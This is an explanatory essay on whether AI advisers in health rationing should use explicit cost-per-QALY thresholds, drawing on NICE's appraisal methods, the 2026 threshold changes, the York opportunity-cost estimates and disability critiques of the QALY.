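# Should AI advisers in health rationing use explicit cost-effectiveness thresholds?

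## Rationing, QALYs and cost-effectiveness thresholds

Rationing in health care means deciding who goes without beneficial care because resources are limited. Every health system rations care, whether by price, queues or rules. Some countries do part of this openly through health technology assessment (HTA), the formal evaluation of a treatment's benefits and costs to inform a funding decision. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does this work. It advises the National Health Service (NHS) on new treatments and judges them partly by their cost per unit of health gained. A payer's cost-effectiveness threshold is the highest cost per unit of health gained at which it normally regards a treatment as good value.

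AI systems have begun to advise the people who make or influence health rationing decisions. An AI adviser is any AI system whose output informs a decision about who or what gets health resources, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Its advice implies a trade-off between cost and health even if it never mentions money. Whoever commissions or builds one must therefore decide whether it should use an explicit threshold, which is hard without knowing what a threshold measures.

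### Fixed budgets and opportunity cost

The government sets the NHS budget, which does not grow when NICE recommends a new drug. The NHS has to pay for the drug with money it would have spent on other care. Economists call the health lost elsewhere as a result the opportunity cost.

This loss is easy to overlook. Lomas, Ochalek and Faria point out in *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* that NICE can neither tell the NHS what to cut to pay for a new drug nor work out what it is likely to cut. The loss falls on services at the margin, which expand when money is plentiful and shrink when it is tight, but are unlikely to close completely. The paper lists five forms the cut may take (deterrence, delay, dilution, deflection and denial), and only denial looks much like rationing to the patient. Patients who gain from a new drug share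 a diagnosis and often have a charity to speak for them, while those who lose are mostly unaware of their loss.

### The QALY

An analyst comparing a drug with the unknown services it would displace needs a unit that applies to treatments as different as hip operations and chemotherapy. NICE uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health or the equivalent in a longer period of poorer health. Each state of health has a weight, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. The analyst multiplies that weight by the number of years a patient spends in the state, so two years at a weight of 0.5 make one QALY.

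To set the weights, patients describe their own health, preferably on a standard questionnaire called the EQ-5D, and a representative sample of the UK public values each description by making choices. In one common method, the time trade-off, an interviewer asks people to imagine ten years in some state of health and say how many of those years they would give up to spend the rest in full health. Someone who would give up four values the state at 0.6. QALY calculations rely on the same rate holding over any length of time, so that person should also be willing to give up two years out of five. NICE acknowledges this assumption, called constant proportional trade-off, in its manual and asks anyone who thinks it fails in a particular case to provide evidence.

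Now take an imaginary treatment, A. It raises a patient's quality of life from 0.6 to 0.8 for two years and makes no difference to how long the patient lives. The gain is 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 QALYs. It costs £12,000 more than current care. (NICE discounts future costs and health at 3.5% a year, which would trim the gain to about 0.39. The example leaves discounting out.)

### From a ratio to a verdict

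The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra QALYs it gives over current care. For treatment A that is £12,000 ÷ 0.4, or £30,000 per QALY. To decide whether to fund the treatment, a payer with a fixed budget also needs to know what else the £30,000 would buy, even though many people would pay that much for another year in full health.

In principle, a health system could find its threshold by listing everything it might fund in order of cost per QALY, then paying for items from the cheapest upwards until the money runs out. The threshold is the cost per QALY of the last item funded, and any new treatment above it would displace something that gave more health for the same money. Nobody has such a list. NICE acknowledges in its manual that it lacks complete information on the competing programmes, and it works with a range instead, currently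 £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. NICE (2025) told the public that a medicine should typically generate one extra year of perfect health, or the equivalent, for no more than the threshold. A single decision rule also makes funding decisions more consistent and predictable, according to *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, a commentary from the health economics research group OHE.

Researchers have also estimated the cost of a QALY from how health changes when NHS spending changes. Lomas and colleagues cite an estimate for 2008/09 of 773 QALYs for every £10 million, or £12,936 per QALY. Based on this estimate, the Department of Health and Social Care uses £15,000 per QALY in its own impact assessments.

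The word "threshold" is used for two different kinds of number. The £15,000 figure is an estimate of opportunity cost, or what the NHS gives up. NICE's range is a policy threshold, a rule about what to accept, which may or may not match the opportunity cost. *Cost effectiveness thresholds in policy and practice* (2026) examines the gap between the two in HTA guidelines more widely.

Net health benefit brings the threshold into the calculation itself. It is the QALYs gained minus the QALYs that the extra cost would have bought at a given threshold:

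net health benefit = QALYs gained − (extra cost ÷ threshold)

At £15,000 per QALY, the £12,000 spent on treatment A would have bought 0.8 QALYs for other patients. Treatment A gives 0.4, so the population is 0.4 QALYs worse off for each patient who gets it, though this result depends on the threshold.

| Threshold (per QALY) | QALYs that £12,000 would buy elsewhere | Net health benefit of treatment A |
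|---|---|---|
| £15,000 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| £25,000 | 0.48 | −0.08 |
| £30,000 | 0.40 | 0 |
| £35,000 | 0.34 | about +0.06 |

The treatment is the same in every row, so whether it produces a net gain or loss depends on the threshold chosen. For a thousand patients, the top row shows a loss of 400 QALYs and the bottom row a gain of nearly 60. The result also changes sign between the two ends of NICE's current range.

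The rows are not equally accurate, though, because at most one threshold can match the health that the NHS actually gives up. If the true figure is near £15,000, a committee that approves treatment A because £30,000 falls inside its range causes a net loss of health. It may have good reasons to accept that loss, and NICE's manual lets committees recommend a treatment with a negative net health benefit when, for example, they give extra weight to the severely ill.

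When a treatment costs more and does more good, comparing its ICER with the threshold gives the same answer as checking whether its net health benefit is positive. In other cases the ratio can mislead. Suppose a service withdraws treatment A, saving £12,000 and losing 0.4 QALYs per patient. The ratio is £30,000 per QALY, but a high ratio now favours the change. At a £25,000 threshold, the withdrawal has a net health benefit of +0.08 QALYs per patient. An AI adviser that compared ICERs with a threshold and ignored the direction of the change would get every such case wrong.

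Ratios also become unstable when the health gain is tiny. If treatment A's benefit fell to 0.004 QALYs, its ICER would rise to £3 million. If the benefit fell to zero, the ICER would be undefined, but the net health benefit would fall by only 0.4 QALYs. This instability makes it hard to put a confidence interval around a ratio, a problem that led Stinnett and Mullahy (1998) to propose net health benefit as an alternative in *Net Health Benefits*. NICE now asks for both measures.

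### Three levels of decision

These calculations are used only to decide which treatments a health system funds. An AI adviser may also help decide how a service prioritises its patients and what an individual patient is offered.

AI is in use at all three. On funding, *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in NICE Clinical Guidelines* (Olewinska, Benayed and colleagues, 2026) found published NICE appraisals that reported using AI to screen the literature and extract data. NHS Cheshire and Merseyside's *How AI is transforming patient care and tackling waiting lists* describes AI tools that already help clinicians in that part of north-west England to prioritise patients. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that in six US states, private companies that the government invited to use AI now review requests for more than a dozen procedures, patient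 by patient, before Medicare (the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans) will pay.

AI use will probably grow considerably at the funding level. In its delivery plan for 2026/27, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, NICE says it believes industry already uses AI for several health technology assessment tasks, and it aims to halve the staff time spent on each piece of guidance by 2030.

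One threshold does not automatically serve all three levels, because opportunity cost depends on what is scarce in each decision and on who loses when somebody else gains.

On a waiting list for surgery, operating theatre time is scarce, and using it for one patient delays the next. Doctors already take account of this. Kasteridis, Siciliani and Sivey (2026), in *Waiting Time Prioritisation for Public and Private Providers*, studied hip replacements in England between 2015 and 2021 and found that waiting times differed by at least 15 days between the patients in the worst and the best health before the operation. Suppose surgery would raise one patient's quality of life from 0.4 to 0.8 and another's from 0.6 to 0.8. The first loses about 0.008 QALYs for each week of delay and the second about 0.004, and the two operations cost the same whoever goes first. On health grounds, the first patient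 should therefore go first at any cost-effectiveness threshold. If her operation takes twice as long, her advantage disappears, since the surgeon could treat two of the milder cases in the same time. An adviser therefore needs a rate of exchange between health and theatre hours, which a threshold in pounds per QALY does not supply.

Applying a threshold to a single patient causes a different problem, because an ICER is an average over a group. Suppose the maker of treatment A cuts its price, so that the extra cost falls to £9,600 and the ICER to £24,000, and NICE recommends it. For a patient who will probably benefit for one year instead of two, the ratio is £48,000, and an adviser that applied a £25,000 threshold to her would advise against treatment. But the average that NICE accepted already included patients like her. NICE's manual allows a committee to exclude a subgroup only on clear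 evidence that the group's characteristics affect the result, and with attention to equality law. Once a recommendation carries a funding requirement, the NHS bodies that buy care normally have three months to make the money available. Applying the threshold again to individual patients lets whoever configured the software reopen a decision that has already been through this process.

The £9,600 would still do more good elsewhere if it really goes elsewhere, but whether it does depends on the health system. NHS money that one patient does not use stays in a budget for other patients. In the Medicare pilot, which CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, has scheduled to last until the end of 2031, the reviewing companies earn a share of the savings when a request does not end in a payment, so part of the money goes to them. (A clinician must review every denial, and a company forfeits its payment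 for a case if the patient wins on appeal.) In private insurance, a costly new treatment may push up premiums until some people drop their cover, and Lomas and colleagues note that measuring the health lost that way requires a different form of analysis. A threshold from NICE's manual would therefore be a poor fit for an American insurer's software, even with the currency converted.

### Stating, silence and deferral

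Advice for or against treatment A implies a view on whether £30,000 is too much to pay for a QALY, unless some other consideration decides the matter. Designers of an AI adviser can choose between stating, silence and deferral. Under stating, the adviser names the threshold it applies. It might report that, at £25,000 per QALY, other patients would lose more health than treatment A provides. Under silence, the adviser makes its recommendation without mentioning cost-effectiveness. Under deferral, it leaves the trade-off to a person or an institution, for instance by giving a committee the figures of 0.4 QALYs and £12,000 without a recommendation.

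## How NICE uses its threshold and who sets it

In England, the obvious source for an AI adviser's cost-effectiveness threshold is NICE's manual. NICE's committees apply a range of £25,000 to £35,000 near the end of a long procedure, with several rules for departing from it, and do not use either figure as a cut-off. Since March 2026, ministers have had the power to set the range.

### From the company's evidence to the duty to fund

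NICE evaluates most new drugs through technology appraisals. A recent one concerns lenacapavir, an injection from the American company Gilead that protects people against HIV for six months. Drugs that prevent HIV in people who do not have it are called PrEP (pre-exposure prophylaxis).

An appraisal begins with a scope, which defines the patients and the existing treatments used for comparison. NICE consulted on the scope for lenacapavir in March 2025. In May it invited Gilead, HIV charities, professional bodies and the makers of rival drugs to take part.

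The company then submits its clinical evidence and an economic model. The model simulates a group of patients over many years, once with the new drug and once with current care, and adds up the costs and QALYs in each case to calculate an ICER. Because the company has an interest in a low ICER, an external assessment group (for lenacapavir, a team at the University of Bristol) reviews the submission. Other participants can ask to inspect the model.

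Next, an independent committee discusses the evidence, partly in public. Members of the public attended the open session of the first lenacapavir meeting on 3 March 2026, along with Gilead's representatives, invited experts and the external reviewers (NICE, 2026). NICE publishes the committee's draft guidance for comment, and the committee meets again to consider the replies. Participants can appeal against the final draft or the way NICE arrived at it. If the final guidance recommends the drug, the NHS has a legal duty to fund it, as do local authorities when the drug is part of their public health services.

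The process is slow. NICE issued its draft guidance on lenacapavir nearly sixteen months after inviting participants to join the appraisal, though that included a pause for price negotiations. NICE and NHS England are piloting an initial assessment that takes six months instead of twelve, according to pharmaphorum's *UK pilots shorter NICE appraisal for new medicines* (2026).

### What the committee does with an ICER

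An economic model produces many ICERs, one for each set of assumptions, and the committee starts by deciding which is the most plausible. If that figure is below £25,000 per QALY, the committee normally recommends the drug. If it refuses, it has to explain what is implausible or uncertain about the estimate.

Above £25,000, the committee must also consider how certain the ICER is, whether the drug has benefits that the QALY calculation leaves out, and how it affects health inequalities. The committee gives these factors more weight as the ICER rises towards £35,000. Beyond £35,000, NICE requires "an increasingly stronger case", but it sets no ICER above which the committee must reject a drug.

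The range therefore marks where the burden of argument shifts. Two sensible committees might disagree about Treatment A, the imaginary treatment with an ICER of £30,000. Software that compared its ICER with a single number would give a verdict, whereas NICE's rules only give the committee a list of things to discuss.

The decision in such a case can depend on how uncertain the evidence is. A committee will normally be warier of an ICER of £28,000 based on a short trial and much extrapolation than of the same figure based on years of follow-up. It also wants stronger evidence as the total cost to the NHS rises. It can be more lenient where good evidence is hard to collect, as with rare diseases, children and some complex technologies, but it should be cautious when better evidence could have been collected.

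If a drug might be cost-effective and more data could show whether it is, the committee can recommend "managed access". The NHS then pays for the drug from a dedicated fund for up to five years while the data are collected. This carries a risk for patients, because if the committee later turns the drug down, those who have not yet had it cannot start.

NICE's draft guidance on lenacapavir, published on 9 September 2026, shows how these judgements combine. The committee accepted that the injection reduces the risk of HIV more than daily pills or no PrEP, and that it probably works as well as cabotegravir, an injection given every two months, but still decided against lenacapavir. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE rejects long-acting HIV prevention treatment lenacapavir for NHS use* (2026) reports that the cost-effectiveness estimates were above NICE's range. The committee was also unsure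 how closely the people in the trials resembled those at risk in the UK, and how many people at high risk would catch HIV without PrEP. Fierce Pharma's *In draft guidance, NICE rebuffs Gilead's twice-a-year PrEP med for national coverage* adds that there was doubt about how many people the economic model should assume would switch from injections to pills, and how it should represent the effect of HIV on quality of life.

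Doubts like these can change an ICER substantially. Suppose a preventive injection costs an extra £2,000 per person and each infection it prevents saves 5 QALYs. If it prevents one infection per hundred people, the NHS pays £200,000 for 5 QALYs, or £40,000 per QALY. If it prevents two, the ICER is £20,000. (Savings on treating the infection would lower both figures.) The drug and its price are the same, but a different assumption about how many people would be infected without it moves the ICER from above the range to below it.

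Cutting a drug's price lowers its ICER without new evidence. NICE told the journal that Gilead's current price for lenacapavir was too high for the drug's added benefits over existing treatments. It said it had paused the appraisal for commercial talks, which failed. So NICE's range also affects what companies can charge.

An injection's cost-effectiveness also depends on who receives it, because it adds less benefit for people who do well on PrEP pills. NICE had recommended cabotegravir only for people who could not use the pills effectively, about 1,000 a year, and Gilead did not accept the same limit for lenacapavir (Collins, 2026, *NICE fails to approve lenacapavir for HIV PrEP*).

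Outsiders often cannot check the resulting ICER because they do not know the price. NICE's *Cabotegravir for preventing HIV-1 infection in adults and young people* (2025) notes that the NHS gets a discount whose size is confidential. Collins calls this kind of secrecy archaic and sees no commercial reason for it. An AI adviser that works from list prices will overstate the ICER of any drug with a secret discount, and one that has the real prices cannot show its users the calculation.

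The committee was due to reconsider lenacapavir on 3 November 2026. A few days earlier the drug was still unavailable for prevention, according to National AIDS Trust's *Lenacapavir could be a game-changer for HIV prevention* (2026). The charity and 18 other HIV organisations had written to Gilead, NICE and the NHS in England and Wales calling for action.

### Severe illness, rare diseases and cures

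NICE normally counts every QALY equally, whoever gains it. It makes several exceptions, and calls them modifiers when they account for something the QALY estimate leaves out. The most precise one gives extra weight to QALYs gained by severely ill patients.

NICE measures severity by how much future health people with a condition lose under current NHS care. The absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs that people of the same age and sex in the general population can expect over the rest of their lives, minus the number that people with the condition can expect. The proportional shortfall is that loss divided by what the general population can expect. Each has its own cut-offs, and the committee uses whichever gives the higher weight.

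| Weight on each QALY | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.85 | Below 12 QALYs |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 QALYs |
| 1.7 | 0.95 or more | 18 QALYs or more |

Suppose healthy 20-year-olds can expect 22 more QALYs after discounting, and those with some disease can expect 3.5. The absolute shortfall is 18.5 QALYs, which gets a weight of 1.7, although the proportional shortfall of 84% would not have given any extra weight on its own. People in their seventies who could otherwise expect 8 QALYs, but have an illness that leaves them 0.3, lose only 7.7 QALYs. That is 96% of their future health, so the weight is again 1.7. If NICE looked only at absolute shortfall, nobody who could expect fewer than 12 QALYs without their illness would qualify for extra weight.

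If treatment A were for patients this ill, its 0.4 QALYs would count as 0.68 and its ICER would fall from £30,000 to about £17,600. A weight of 1.7 has the same effect as raising the standard range to £42,500 to £59,500. Other patients still lose the same amount of health. At £25,000 per QALY, treatment A's net health benefit is +0.20 with the weight and −0.08 without it. NICE asks for both versions so that the committee can see how much health other patients lose because of the preference for the severely ill.

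Shortfall depends on current care, so once the NHS routinely uses the first good drug for a disease, patients have less health left to lose and the second drug may no longer qualify for the weight. The weight also does not yet apply to medical devices and digital products.

The Netherlands adjusts the threshold itself for severity. Its National Health Care Institute has used reference values of €20,000, €50,000 and €80,000 per QALY, rising with the proportional shortfall, which is the share of their remaining healthy life that patients lose to the disease. A treatment for a mild condition therefore faces a much stricter test there than one for a deadly disease. NICE never gives a QALY a weight below 1, so it doesn't hold treatments for mild conditions to a stricter test than its standard threshold.

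NICE has a separate programme for ultra-rare diseases, called highly specialised technologies, with a starting threshold of £100,000 per QALY. NICE gives extra weight to a treatment that adds more than 10 QALYs over a patient's lifetime, and the weight rises in equal steps to 3 at a gain of 30 QALYs. A gain of 20 QALYs therefore doubles the effective threshold to £200,000, and the maximum is £300,000. NICE justifies these figures on the grounds that medicines for very few patients are hard to develop and to gather evidence on.

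NICE allows a lower discount rate for some cures, 1.5% a year instead of the standard 3.5%. A cure costs a great deal at the start and may add health for decades, so discounting shrinks its benefits much more than its costs. A QALY thirty years from now counts as 0.36 of a QALY today at the standard rate and 0.64 at the lower one. NICE estimates that its approach to such treatments lets the NHS pay prices about 10% higher on average, and gives a drug for neuroblastoma, an aggressive childhood cancer, as an example.

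NICE has no fixed weight for health inequalities. If robust evidence shows that a treatment substantially affects them, the committee can extend the range, as it did for a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease. It must give its reasons and consider what other patients would lose. An AI adviser could calculate a severity weight from the table above, but it could not look up how far to extend the range for inequalities.

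### How the range changed in 2026

NICE announced an increase in its standard range, previously £20,000 to £30,000, on 1 December 2025, at the same time as a trade deal between the UK and the United States. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* (2025) notes that this was the first formal rise since NICE was founded in 1999.

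Under the deal, the United States agreed not to impose tariffs on British medicines for three years. In return, the UK is to raise its spending on branded drugs from about 0.3% of GDP to 0.6% over ten years. pharmaphorum's *Changes to UK's VPAG* cites an industry estimate that this will add around £1 billion to spending between 2026 and 2028. The UK planned to reach 0.6% through the higher threshold and a new set of quality-of-life weights for states of health.

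On 9 December 2025, eight days after NICE announced the new range, the government opened a consultation on giving ministers the power to direct NICE's threshold. The new regulations came into force on 24 March 2026, and NICE updated its manual a week later.

Ministers can set only the thresholds for technology appraisals and for the ultra-rare disease programme. NICE remains responsible for the rest of its methods, and its committees still judge each treatment. Under the regulations, NICE does not have to consult on changes to its methods that follow from a ministerial direction.

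### Ministers and NICE's independence

Many respondents to the consultation saw a threat to NICE's independence. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports results from 203 respondents. Of those who gave written answers about the new power, 40% raised concerns about political interference. Of all respondents, 76% disagreed with the proposal to drop the duty to consult.

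The 57% disagreement with limiting the power to the standard threshold is harder to interpret, because many of these respondents opposed the power altogether, while others, mostly from business, wanted ministers to control more of NICE's methods. Respondents chose to take part, so none of these percentages measures public opinion.

The government replied that the threshold is a matter of public policy, because it reflects how much of the health budget should go to new treatments. On this view, elected ministers should set it, and NICE could not meaningfully consult on a decision that was not its to make. NICE's chief executive, Samantha Roberts, similarly said it was right for the government to decide the level of health spending in a tax-funded service.

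There are good reasons for the government to set the threshold. Choosing between new drugs and, for example, more nurses means choosing between groups of patients, and voters can remove a government but not a NICE committee. It is also clearer now who is responsible for the threshold.

But the argument covers only part of the threshold's purpose. NICE's manual still ties the range to opportunity cost, which is a question of fact that ministers cannot settle by issuing a direction. A threshold also does not set the level of health spending, as Roberts's remark might suggest it does. If the budget does not grow to match, a higher threshold moves money from other care to new drugs. Researchers have tried to estimate how much health other patients will lose through the deal.

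NICE keeps some independence despite ministers' power to change its threshold. The lenacapavir committee was free to use the new range, which applies to appraisals that were already under way, and it still rejected the drug. But ministers now control the standard by which NICE judges drugs, and they can change it for reasons that have little to do with health, as the trade deal showed.

Dearden (2026), in *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare*, accused the government of putting Donald Trump and the drug companies before patients, and announced legal action. By August activists had filed a court challenge calling the change an illegal seizure of power, according to Salud y Fármacos' *Activistas presentan una impugnación legal por «apropiación ilegal de poder»* (2026). No ruling has been reported. The chairs of six parliamentary committees also asked the National Audit Office,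 which audits government spending, to investigate the deal's effect on the NHS, according to pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS* (2026).

### First results, and where the old range survives

NICE recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, about 70 a year, and expects the higher threshold range to add three to five a year, an increase of roughly 4 to 7%. The 91% excludes drugs that companies never submit, perhaps because they expect a refusal. pharmaphorum argues that the number of these drugs should be a key measure of whether the changes work.

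Besides leading to more approvals, a higher range lets companies charge more for drugs that NICE would have recommended anyway. A drug that adds 0.4 QALYs can cost up to £8,000 more than current care if the limit is £20,000 per QALY, and up to £10,000 more if the limit is £25,000. The Pharmaceutical Journal reported that the NHS in England could spend 25% more on new medicines.

Early results come mainly from the industry. Marshall (2026), in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, describes a 19 November 2026 report by the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry that found access to new medicines had improved. The association represents the companies that gain from the change, and its figure of 15,000 includes patients who benefit but not those who lose other care.

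The increase applies only to technology appraisals, so NICE still uses £20,000 to £30,000 for its clinical guidelines and its other guidance on devices and digital products. An ICER of £32,000 is now within the range for a drug in an appraisal but above it for a rehabilitation programme in a guideline. Unlike appraisals, guidelines also do not oblige the NHS to pay for what they recommend. Most business respondents to the government's consultation wanted the power to cover all NICE guidance on spending, but 53% of respondents overall disagreed, and the government left the other programmes out.

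The threshold increase is not retrospective. NICE does not routinely reopen refusals, although a company can ask for a new appraisal if it has a good reason, such as significant new evidence. Two drugs with the same ICER may therefore receive different decisions because the committee considered them in different years. Anyone who builds NICE's range into an AI adviser has to record the programme and period for each figure so that the adviser applies the right one.

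Germany doesn't use a threshold. Its public insurers pay for nearly all new drugs from the day they go on sale. A committee of doctors, hospitals and insurers then grades how much each drug adds to existing treatment, and the insurers' national association uses the grade to negotiate a price with the company. This process doesn't require anyone to decide what a QALY is worth, although each agreed price implies a value.

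## Criticisms of QALY thresholds and the replies

Germany avoids setting a cost-per-QALY threshold, but England has one. Economists at the University of York think England's threshold is too high, while drug companies think it is too low. Other critics object to the QALY itself, because of how it treats disabled people or because a total of QALYs doesn't show who gets them. These objections call for different remedies. The builder of an AI adviser can quickly change the threshold, but a fault in the QALY affects every calculation the adviser makes.

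### What the NHS gives up for a QALY

To judge whether NICE's range is too high, economists need to know how much health the NHS produces with the last few million pounds of its budget. Nobody can observe that directly, so the York team inferred it from differences between places.

In 2008, 152 local bodies called primary care trusts bought care for their local populations, and their accounts divided spending among 23 broad disease areas, such as cancer and respiratory illness. *Health Opportunity Costs*, a later study of the uncertainties in this work, describes the method. The economists first estimated how a trust with a slightly larger budget divided the extra money among the disease areas. They then estimated how far extra spending on a disease reduced deaths from it. Because places with sicker people get more money, a simple comparison of trusts could make spending look as if it caused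 deaths. The economists therefore adjusted for need and used instrumental variables, which rely on differences in spending caused by factors that affect mortality in no other way.

*Estimating Social Variation in the Health Effects of Changes in Health Care* reports a cost of £17,663 per year of life saved. At that rate, an area given an extra £5 million would save about 283 years of life.

To convert years of life to QALYs, the economists made the bolder assumption that extra spending reduces the whole burden of ill health by the same proportion as it reduces the burden of early death. They could detect an effect on deaths in only 11 of the 23 disease areas. In others, such as mental health, care mostly improves people's lives and does less to prolong them. The assumption gave a figure of £12,936 per QALY, from which the government's £15,000 derives. Later York estimates have not been higher,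 and the published figures run from about £6,000 to £13,000.

If £15,000 is roughly right, NICE's approvals have done more harm than good. *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* (Cross, Claxton and Hill, 2026) cites an estimate that the drugs NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020 produced 3.75 million QALYs but deprived other patients of about 5 million. This supports a lower threshold, but it is hardly an argument against having one, since the calculation depends on a threshold.

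### The trade deal and 229,000 deaths

In a July 2026 article in The BMJ, Cross and colleagues examined how the trade deal with the United States would affect other patients. Claxton had led the team behind the £12,936 estimate. Cross and colleagues concluded that the deal would probably lead to 229,000 excess deaths by 2036, and compared this with 137,000 in the covid-19 pandemic between March 2020 and June 2022. BMJ Group classed the article as analysis and opinion, though outside experts had reviewed it.

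They assumed that the government meets its targets for spending on new medicines, which rise from 0.35% of GDP in 2028 to 0.6% in 2036, that GDP grows by 1.5% a year, and that the NHS gets no extra funding to cover the cost. On these assumptions, the deal costs the NHS in England £1.3 billion in 2028, £8.8 billion in 2036 and £44.7 billion in total. They then calculated the resulting deaths, using estimates of how NHS spending affects mortality. Worse health also raises the cost of social care, and including that effect brings the total to 291,000 deaths.

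The published figures are not quite consistent. The article gives a cost of £153,000 for each death averted, but £44.7 billion divided by £153,000 is about 292,000 deaths, which matches the total including social care. Dividing by the headline figure of 229,000 deaths gives about £195,000 per death.

A published reply, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, objects that the article counts the cost of the medicines but not the health they produce. It also argues that the NHS might cut its least useful services first, in which case patients would lose less than the average that the York method measures. The article also omits the fact that drug prices often fall by more than 90% once patents expire. Finally, the reply argues that refusing the deal would not have preserved the old arrangement, because tariffs and delayed drug launches might have followed.

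Its most striking argument applies the same method to doctors' pay. Resident doctors in England, who are still in training, earned 35.2% more on average in 2026/27 than four years earlier, while the NHS had funding for rises of about 2% a year. The reply puts the excess at £15–18 billion between 2026 and 2036. At £153,000 per death, plus 12% for social care, that comes to between 110,000 and 130,000 deaths. The reply does not believe this number, and offers it to show that the method produces pandemic-sized figures wherever anyone applies it. (The 12% probably counts social care twice, for the reason above. At £195,000 per death the range would be about 77,000 to 92,000.)

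The comparison with pay is a weaker objection than it seems. A pay rise that the NHS has to fund from its existing budget does take money from patient care, so an economist who believes in opportunity cost should accept that it reduces patients' health. The reply is stronger on the missing benefits, but including them would probably not reverse the result if the £15,000 figure is right. Suppose every extra pound bought new health at £25,000 per QALY, the bottom of NICE's range. Other patients would lose a QALY for every £15,000, so the new drugs would make up only 60% of the loss. That share would be lower if some of the money went on higher prices for drugs the NHS would have bought anyway, and higher if the deal brought in drugs that later became cheap.

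Much also depends on whether the NHS pays. The ABPI, the drug companies' trade body, says in *Time to emphasise the economics in health economics* that the government has confirmed that other NHS services will not lose funding, and that the money would not otherwise have gone to them. Cross and colleagues reply in effect that the NHS must find the money from allocations made six months before the deal. If the Treasury adds the full amount, the loss falls on taxpayers or other public services, and the York estimates no longer measure it.

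### The case for a higher number

The top of NICE's range would now be about £56,794 if it had followed inflation since 1999, according to the ABPI's *We're not doing everything we can*. Jordan's *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?*, also written for the ABPI, points out that the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising government policies, values a QALY at £70,000.

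Neither figure measures opportunity cost. Inflation raises the wages and prices the NHS pays, but better methods and cheaper generic drugs can offset that, so the cost of producing a QALY need not rise at the same rate. The Green Book's figure is the value society places on a QALY. If society values a QALY at £70,000 and the NHS can produce one for £15,000, that is a reason to give the NHS a larger budget, but not to spend £70,000 of the present budget on one QALY when the same money would buy more than four.

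A better argument for a higher number is that the York estimates are too low. Jordan notes that the £15,000 is in 2016 prices and would have been £19,085 by the end of 2024. Zamora and Towse (2023), in *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England*, question how the estimates convert deaths into QALYs. A panel of experts had judged that spending has a proportionately larger effect on QALYs than on mortality, which would make the cost per QALY lower still. Zamora and Towse argue that the panel's answers concerned effects over several years and so cannot be used to correct a model of a single year. They favour a scenario in which extra spending improves quality of life less and the cost per QALY is £22,497. Adjusting that figure for inflation by the same proportion that raises £12,936 to £19,085 would give about £33,000, within NICE's present range.

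The £15,000 figure is the best-supported estimate, but it depends heavily on an assumption that cannot be tested with the mortality data, and its uncertainty range includes the bottom of NICE's range. I would therefore not configure an adviser to treat it as a measured constant, as it would a drug's price.

Drug companies also complain of unequal treatment. According to the reply to Cross and colleagues, medicines account for less than 12% of NHS spending but nearly half of all published cost-effectiveness analyses. Jordan adds that the NHS would not fund many routine services, including maternity care, if it judged them as strictly as medicines. Cross and colleagues, on the other hand, list programmes that cost far less per QALY than any threshold, such as brief advice and walking groups for inactive people, at £495 to £2,754. Both points favour applying a threshold to more of what the NHS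 does.

### Disability and added years of life

Suppose a drug gives ten more years of life to everyone with a certain fatal illness and costs £250,000 per patient. Some patients are otherwise in full health. Others have a disability, unaffected by the drug, that gives their health a weight of 0.5. The drug produces 10 QALYs for each patient in full health, at £25,000 per QALY, and 5 QALYs for each disabled patient, at £50,000 per QALY. At a threshold of £30,000, the drug is cost-effective only for the patients otherwise in full health, though every patient gains the same ten years.

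The philosopher John Harris argued that QALYs put disabled people in double jeopardy, because they already live with a disability and then also get lower priority for treatment that would keep them alive. NICE's rules on subgroups make it unlikely that patients would be divided by disability, but the same problem can arise when an illness disables everyone who has it. A drug that keeps those patients alive without restoring their health produces few QALYs, however well it works.

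Defenders of the QALY point out that the same arithmetic favours treatments that relieve disability. Raising someone's quality of life from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.4 QALYs a year, a gain that isn't possible for a person already in full health. Giving extra weight to severe illness can also offset part of the disadvantage.

Another possible remedy is to use disabled people's ratings of their own health, which are often higher than outsiders expect, instead of the general public's ratings. This helps those who need treatment to extend their lives but harms those who could be cured. If patients rate their health at 0.8 and the public rates it at 0.5, using the patients' ratings would raise the credit for an extra year of life from 0.5 to 0.8, but cut the credit for a year of complete cure from 0.5 to 0.2.

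The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American research body, uses a measure called the equal value of life years gained alongside the QALY. This measure gives every added year of life the same weight, about 0.85, an average for the American population. Improvements in quality of life during years the patient would have lived anyway count as they do in QALYs.

| What the treatment does | QALYs | Equal-value life years |
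|---|---|---|
| Adds ten years at a weight of 1 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Adds ten years at a weight of 0.5 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Adds nine years at a weight of 0.9 | 8.1 | about 7.7 |
| Raises ten years from 0.5 to 0.8 | 3 | 3 |

The new measure removes the difference between the top two rows but creates other problems. It ranks ten added years at a quality weight of 0.5 above nine at 0.9, although most patients would surely choose the nine better years. It also gives companies no reward for making the added years less painful, which would hurt disabled patients, among others. And when the budget is fixed, extra credit for prolonging life leaves less money for care that improves its quality.

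The disability objection is therefore a serious objection to the QALY, but it does not rule out thresholds. *Health Technology Assessment Process for Oncology Drugs* reports that the institute still uses $100,000 and $150,000 as its standard thresholds and gives results per equal-value life year as well as per QALY. Payers can then see when a verdict depends on how the analyst valued added life.

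American law takes roughly the same position. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 prohibits the federal government from using a dollars-per-QALY threshold, or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, to decide what Medicare covers or pays for. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices but forbids it to use research in a way that treats extending the life of a disabled, elderly or terminally ill person as worth less.

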